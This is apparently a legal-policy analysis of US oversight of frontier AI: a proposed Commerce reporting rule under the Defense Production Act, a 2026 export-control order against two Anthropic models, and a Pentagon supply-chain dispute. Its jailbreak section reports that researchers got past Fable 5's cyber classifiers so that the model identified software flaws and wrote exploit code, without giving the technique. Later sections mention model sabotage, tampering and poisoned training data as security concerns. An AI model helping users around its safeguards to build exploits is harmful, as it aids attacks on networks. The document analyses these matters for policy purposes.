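Commerce then proposed to turn the survey into regular reporting. Its notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on September 11 and gave the public one month to comment.

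Suppose a company planned in April to start a training run above 10^26 operations in September. By April 15 it would have to email Commerce a notice covering everything it planned through October 15. Commerce would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. It would then have to report every quarter. Even if it trained no other large model, it would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop, so a single training run could lead to about two years of filings.

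The proposed duty covered American citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States, so it could apply to a university or nonprofit laboratory. But Commerce expected it to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all with ample resources, because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which would be about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

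Some definitions would have affected which companies had to report. Commerce counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by counting the pair as one. "Training" included later fine-tuning as well as the first large run.

Commerce also planned to ask about a fourth subject, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national-security risks. It described this subject as part of Biden's mandate, although the order lists only the first three. The questions could also cover subjects other than these four.

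In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected to the computing thresholds. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the proposal and also runs export licensing. Commerce had asked for comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the safe storage of what it called extremely sensitive information. Storage was a serious concern because a government file describing how each leading developer protects its model weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

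### No power to stop a release

Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave Commerce power to delay, restrict or forbid the release of a model. A company could report that its model had helped testers design a biological weapon and release the model the same day. It had to describe its security measures but did not have to meet any minimum standard. Until the testing guidance was ready, the order required a company to disclose tests it had run but did not require it to run any.

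The president can ask a court to stop a violation of the Defense Production Act, but releasing a dangerous model does not violate it. To act on an alarming report, officials would have needed another law, such as export controls, or the company's cooperation. Under the confidentiality rule, outside researchers and the public would normally not have learned what companies reported.

The reports could still have been useful. Under the proposed rule, officials could have learned of a training run up to six months before it began, and they could have asked detailed questions about the finished model. Companies would also have risked prosecution for withholding an answer, a risk they do not face under voluntary testing agreements.

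### Whether the Act allows standing oversight

Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about industrial production to regulate a technology. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wrote that concerns about broader "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job displacement, had driven the order, but section 4.2 relied on a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defense.

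Critics have a more precise argument based on the wording of section 705. Information collected under the section must serve the administration of the Act, whose main powers concern the production and delivery of goods. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist has little to do with whether American industry can supply the Pentagon. The term "industry studies", in the sentence Congress added in 2003, suggests an inquiry with a defined end, as does the requirement to define its scope and purpose in advance. Commerce instead proposed quarterly reports with no end date and questions it could expand at will. On this view, it was using a survey power to supervise companies permanently.

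In its proposal, Commerce argued that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, tanks and signals-intelligence equipment, and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which companies could supply such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. Commerce justified the questions about dangerous abilities on the separate ground that officials might have to invest in defenses if hostile states or terrorists could use a model to develop weapons. It also argued that it needed an ongoing assessment to keep its information current.

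Defenders can also rely on the statute's breadth. Congress let the president require "any person" to keep records and file reports, which seems to allow repeated filings. The power "includes" industry studies, so it need not be limited to them. The Act's definition of national defense also covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

The defenders have the better argument on who must report and whether reports can recur, but their argument on purpose is weaker. A question about the security of model weights fits an industrial survey fairly well, because the Pentagon would not want to depend on a stolen or sabotaged model. Red-team results fit less well, since the most natural reason to collect them is public safety, and Commerce had to link them to possible defense investments. The open-ended fourth subject would have been the hardest to defend. No court appears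 to have ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order.

### The revocation and the renewal of the Act

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had apparently not finished its rule by then. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and there is no sign that Commerce completed it in the two months before the revocation. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the rule, but the revocation removed the instruction it was meant to carry out.

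Section 705 did not change, so another president could revive the duty by executive order while the Act is in force, again without committee consent. A later president could cancel it just as easily. Trump chose voluntary cooperation for frontier models in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, although the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a contract dispute.

The House Financial Services and Senate Banking Committees had no vote on Biden's order, but they have jurisdiction over the Act. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The powers lapsed in October 2025 and returned in November, when Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The fiscal 2026 defense act then extended them to September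 30, 2026. Renewal thus depends on the same kind of must-pass bill that carries AI riders.

The next extension was part of a stopgap spending law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 in August 2026 and the House passed 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed only the Act's expiry date, moving it to December 11, 2026. Trump invoked the Act on October 22 to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

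The main attempt to amend the Act is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April. It would renew the Act through September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee of federal officials to study emerging technologies, with AI among the six fields they would have to consider. The Congressional Research Service describes no provision that would require reports from AI developers or stop a president from demanding them. By mid-August the bill had no Senate companion.

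Representative Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed a simpler five-year renewal in June that would have changed only the expiry date (Palmer 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring again. Under its own wording, section 705, which contains the information power, continues for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions exempt from expiry. A developer that received a demand for information during a lapse could therefore argue that the power had expired with the rest of the Act.

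## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models off the market within hours. The reporting rules of 2023 to 2025 would have let the department question a developer about a dangerous model but not keep the model off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for specified exports. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in the fiscal 2019 defense act, and on the export regulations. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

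### The jailbreak report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would still be some way from getting dangerous help.

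A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported one within two days of the release. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Accounts of how officials learned of the finding rely on unnamed sources and differ somewhat. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Politico's source said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness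 retreat*. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to an Axios report that The Decoder summarized.

The evidence for Chinese involvement is thinner. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear how they had reached that conclusion. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the account has a single source. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company and that it blocks use of its products from inside China.

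### Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models

On Friday, June 12, administration officials tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials including Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Amodei argued that they had misunderstood a narrow finding. Administration officials told Politico that they could not reach him at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

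Anthropic and the administration also describe the pressure differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The Decoder places the 90-minute deadline later, in the formal order that evening.

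The main account from a named person on the government's side is a post by David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Anthropic's public position was consistent with a refusal, since the company said the finding did not justify a recall. An unnamed senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

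The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Several Democrats in Congress told CyberScoop they were concerned that other considerations had driven the export-control order. The earlier dispute makes their concern understandable but does not prove them right. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, which, if true, would make the reversal three days later harder to explain.

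### The letter of June 12

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Lutnick required the company to apply for a license before it sent either model to another country or gave any "foreign person" access to it, inside or outside the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the text, reported that the requirement would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

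His stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). He did not explain why officials saw that risk, and Anthropic had to infer from its conversations that the jailbreak was the cause.

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Americans lost access because the license requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the United States. The requirement applied to an Indian student in Ohio as well as to a customer in India, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export regulations do not count permanent residents or certain refugees as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed each user's immigration status to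 block only the people covered.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have cut off foreign nationals in the United States. Both models were off by 10 p.m., the result officials had requested earlier that day.

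Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. It did give the company a vivid example of the order's harm, but the threat of prosecution alone would explain the shutdown.

### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the letter. Its technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to a person familiar with the talks.

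Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak had added little to an attacker's abilities. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had used a technique that defenders use, not a jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the directive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). It is unclear how many of them had seen Amazon's report.

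In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide that model to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The exemption covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026), but it did not cover Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use a model, since the partners were known organizations and Fable's users could be anyone.

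Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the technical case for the original order looks weaker, but only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view.

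Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Commerce approves exports under ECRA, but Congress has not given the department a general power to approve the release of AI models.

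Anthropic announced four commitments on the same day:

- to give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
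- to work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. They may have helped end the dispute, but they are promises by one company. If Anthropic broke them, Commerce could send another letter, but it could not penalize the company as it could for exporting without a license.

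### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA's section on emerging and foundational technologies. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls and lists informing a person that a license is required as an example. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before. The expert presumably meant interim controls, since Commerce had already issued a few ordinary controls under the same section.

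Congress had therefore foreseen the use of such letters. It is less clear that Commerce could use one on these models, because the section's ordinary process for identifying emerging technologies had not led to a general control on AI models. A challenger could argue that an interim control has to follow such an identification. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for such a slow process.

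The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce administers under ECRA. It allows Commerce to notify a company that specific exports need a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But they call it unprecedented to use this ground to require licenses for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The danger that Russian military intelligence will use the models does not obviously justify cutting off a programmer in Canada. The government's best answer may be that an intelligence officer can open an online account under a false name from anywhere, so a control limited to a few countries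 would be easy to evade.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Both grounds require an export. Fable 5 ran on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. Customers typed questions or sent them through an API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the model, and received answers. They did not receive the model's weights.

Commerce had previously treated this kind of access as outside its rules, stating in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they remain on Commerce's website. Experts who spoke to Reuters made the same objection.

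It is also uncertain whether Commerce can control the models themselves. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify the items for which Fable 5 was necessary. A January 2025 Commerce rule on AI, which the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce, covered model weights but not models as such. Mayer Brown says the 2026 letter would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

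Defenders of the order can point out that export controls have long covered things without physical form, including, as Hoefer notes, software, source code and electronic transmissions of technical data. If an engineer may need a license to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague, it is not absurd to require one for a system that can give the same explanation. Reddie describes this reasoning, which treats access to an AI capability as comparable to access to controlled technical knowledge, and considers it open to debate whether existing law supports it.

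The comparison works best for particular answers. Working attack code that Fable 5 sent to a user abroad might well be a controlled export in some cases. Most of its answers would not be, but Lutnick required a license for all use by foreigners. The critics have the better argument on that point, because the order conflicts with Commerce's published opinions and Lutnick did not explain the change.

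Their argument from a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is weaker. The bill would amend ECRA to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, and Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that lawmakers think Commerce lacks that power today. But members also propose bills to settle doubts about a power an agency may already have, and a bill Congress has not passed is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

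### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had used Fable 5 to build its product, and its software developers in Canada lost access to the model. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported.

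Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, said in response that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion would have faced a difficult case because actions under ECRA are exempt from ordinary court review. Despite such exemptions, courts sometimes hear claims that an agency acted wholly outside its statute, but they seldom accept them. The government would also have argued that judges should defer to it on national security.

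Legion voluntarily dropped its suit after Commerce lifted the controls, so the judge never had to decide the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, so the question of hosted access could stay open through several more such orders. A developer that wants a ruling would have to keep its model offline while it litigated, or risk prosecution.

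### Questions from Congress

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and House Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access, and asked whether other advanced models could face similar restrictions. They set a deadline of June 26, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

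In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of Commerce's export-licensing bureau, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed any. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked whether Jassy's warning had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied. He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, rather than his own bureau, did such assessments. That is a more substantial reason than Lutnick gave in the letter, but it is hard to check without a published evaluation.

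Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. A letter to one company also changes no regulation, so it probably does not trigger ECRA's requirement of advance notice to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Those committees, which gave their consent in 2018, had no formal part in the 2026 decision.

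### The order as a safety rule

The letter imposed a direct duty, which Commerce could enforce with fines and prosecution. It took effect about a day after Jassy's warning, faster than legislation or ordinary rulemaking could have. If Fable 5 really had been helping foreign intelligence services to attack American networks, that speed would have been valuable. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

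The government issued the order without any of the procedure that normally accompanies such a power. Anthropic had several hours of phone calls but no hearing. It received a deadline before a written explanation, and the explanation left out the evidence. No published standard specified what kind of jailbreak would lead to an order or how a developer could get it lifted.

Hoefer describes two approaches the government could have taken to the standard. One is to consider how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's defense fits this approach. It keeps controls rare, and companies do not lose business over abilities that are available elsewhere, but officials need detailed knowledge of every competing model to apply it. The other is to control any model with a sufficiently sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. Officials could act sooner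 and with less analysis, which matters because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, but nearly every frontier model might qualify for control. Commerce never indicated which approach it had used.

Anthropic has proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The score would depend on:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools;
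- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. A published scale would give developers some warning, but if the companies it applies to wrote it, it would need outside checking.

An export rule also fits the danger officials described poorly, because an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. The models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. With such checks, it could have complied with the order and left Fable 5 unchanged for Americans. A developer that built them in advance could keep its domestic business during a similar order, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable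 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another gap. Reddie observes that they have so far avoided export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain a model once it is published. The power Commerce used works on developers that keep control of their models, and those developers are the best placed to fix a flaw after release.

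### The prospect of further orders

Commerce had not turned the letter into a general rule by mid-July. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. He pointed to the president's June 2 executive order, under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government before release. When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, questioned the agency's priorities, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

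Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route, in which Commerce could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that its lists do not yet cover. Every developer would then know the threshold. The control would still have to address hosted access, because the weights of most leading American models never leave the developer's control.

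For now, the order may mainly affect companies that have received no letter. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that declines the voluntary process therefore has to consider that it might get a letter too. Commerce sends these letters privately, and the public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it.

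## Pentagon contract terms and the dispute with Anthropic

Commerce enforced its June 2026 export order against Anthropic with the threat of prosecution. The Pentagon's usual leverage over a developer is commercial. It can refuse to buy from a developer that rejects its terms and keep that developer's products out of its other suppliers' defense work. Such terms can change what a company does outside its government business. In early 2026, the Pentagon used its contract terms to try to remove limits Anthropic had placed on military uses of its models.

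### Section 889 and company-wide conditions

Congress included section 889 in the fiscal 2019 defense act, which also contained the export-control reform. Since August 2019 the section has barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that depend on products from Huawei or ZTE, or, for certain security uses, from three other Chinese makers of radios and cameras. A broader ban took effect a year later, barring agencies from contracting with a company that uses this equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work.

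Suppose an accounting firm has one federal contract and 500 private clients, and an office that serves only the private clients runs its network on Huawei routers. The firm has to replace the routers or give up the federal contract. Under the purchasing regulations, it must make a reasonable inquiry, tell the government whether it uses the equipment, and report any it finds later within one business day. The ban on a company's own use applies to the contract holder but not to its subcontractors.

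Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had singled it out for punishment. A federal judge in Texas rejected the challenge in February 2020 and treated the section as a legitimate decision about how federal agencies spend money.

Congress could write a similar clause for AI, barring agencies from contracting with any developer that releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without an outside test. The clause would cover consumer products, but as a contract condition rather than a direct duty. Replacing routers is a one-time expense, but a testing rule could delay the product that brings in most of a developer's revenue, so a developer with few federal sales might give them up instead.

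### Cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification covers contractors and subcontractors whose own computer systems hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The requirements depend on the information:

- for basic contract information, a company checks itself every year against 15 practices;
- for more sensitive information, it must meet 110 requirements, and many companies need an outside assessor every three years;
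- for the most sensitive programs, it must meet further requirements, and government assessors do the checking.

The Pentagon had required most of these practices for years but had relied on contractors to report their own compliance. Certification made inspection a condition of winning the contract.

Unlike section 889, certification applies only to the systems that handle the government's information. A company can build a separate network for defense work and leave its other systems unchanged. It will improve security throughout the company only if running one secure network costs less than running two separate networks.

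In the fiscal 2020 act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The current certification rule for contracts did not take effect until November 2025, and the Pentagon planned to phase it in over three years. The delay matters for AI because Congress used much the same method in the fiscal 2026 act.

### The AI security requirements of the fiscal 2026 act

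Section 1513 of that act, which tells the Pentagon to set security practices for its AI contractors, covers the AI that the department acquires and associated components such as source code and model weights. Congress listed the subjects of the framework:

- insider threats and staff training;
- the supply chain, including training data that someone has deliberately corrupted;
- tampering with AI systems;
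- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data;
- monitoring and the reporting of incidents.

The framework is to build on existing standards, including the contractor certification, and to scale its demands to the risk.

The Pentagon also chooses which companies face the strictest version of the practices. Once the practices are in contracts, it can enforce them like any other contract term. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026.

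The requirements could still affect a developer's commercial business, since securing a government model may also secure any consumer product that shares its weights or code. But the section is about protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, so a company could follow every practice and still release a model that helps users build weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute with Anthropic began over terms of use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the "Department of War".

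US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

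These limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score but could not block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

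### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

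Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

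On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. This too was a contract condition, and Congress had not voted on it.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the Defense Production Act threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

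Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

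Section 889 stops contractors from using certain equipment, while Hegseth's order would have stopped contractors from doing any commercial business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Congress had authorized section 889, but Lin found no authority for Hegseth's ban.

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, moved to cut off Anthropic within days. Within hours of the break, OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

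### The two supply-chain designations

Hegseth issued formal designations on March 3 under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, came from the fiscal 2011 defense act, when Congress was worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across the government.

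Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. The committees receive an explanation but do not vote on the exclusion.

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defense work.

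Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. The statutes define supply-chain risk differently, which affected both rulings.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
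| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Exclusion in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a brief Anthropic (2026) filed in its other case. In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

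She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

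The government's explanation also changed during the case. In mid-March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. But Anthropic has to train an entirely new model to replace an old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Lin noted that the records contained no explanation of why this testing would miss a hidden flaw.

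The Pentagon's own conduct further weakened its case. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully. Her ruling stops the government from punishing a vendor in this way but does not require it to accept the vendor's terms.

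### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic. In April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

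Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. FASCSA covers "any person" and, in their reading, does not require a bad motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why.

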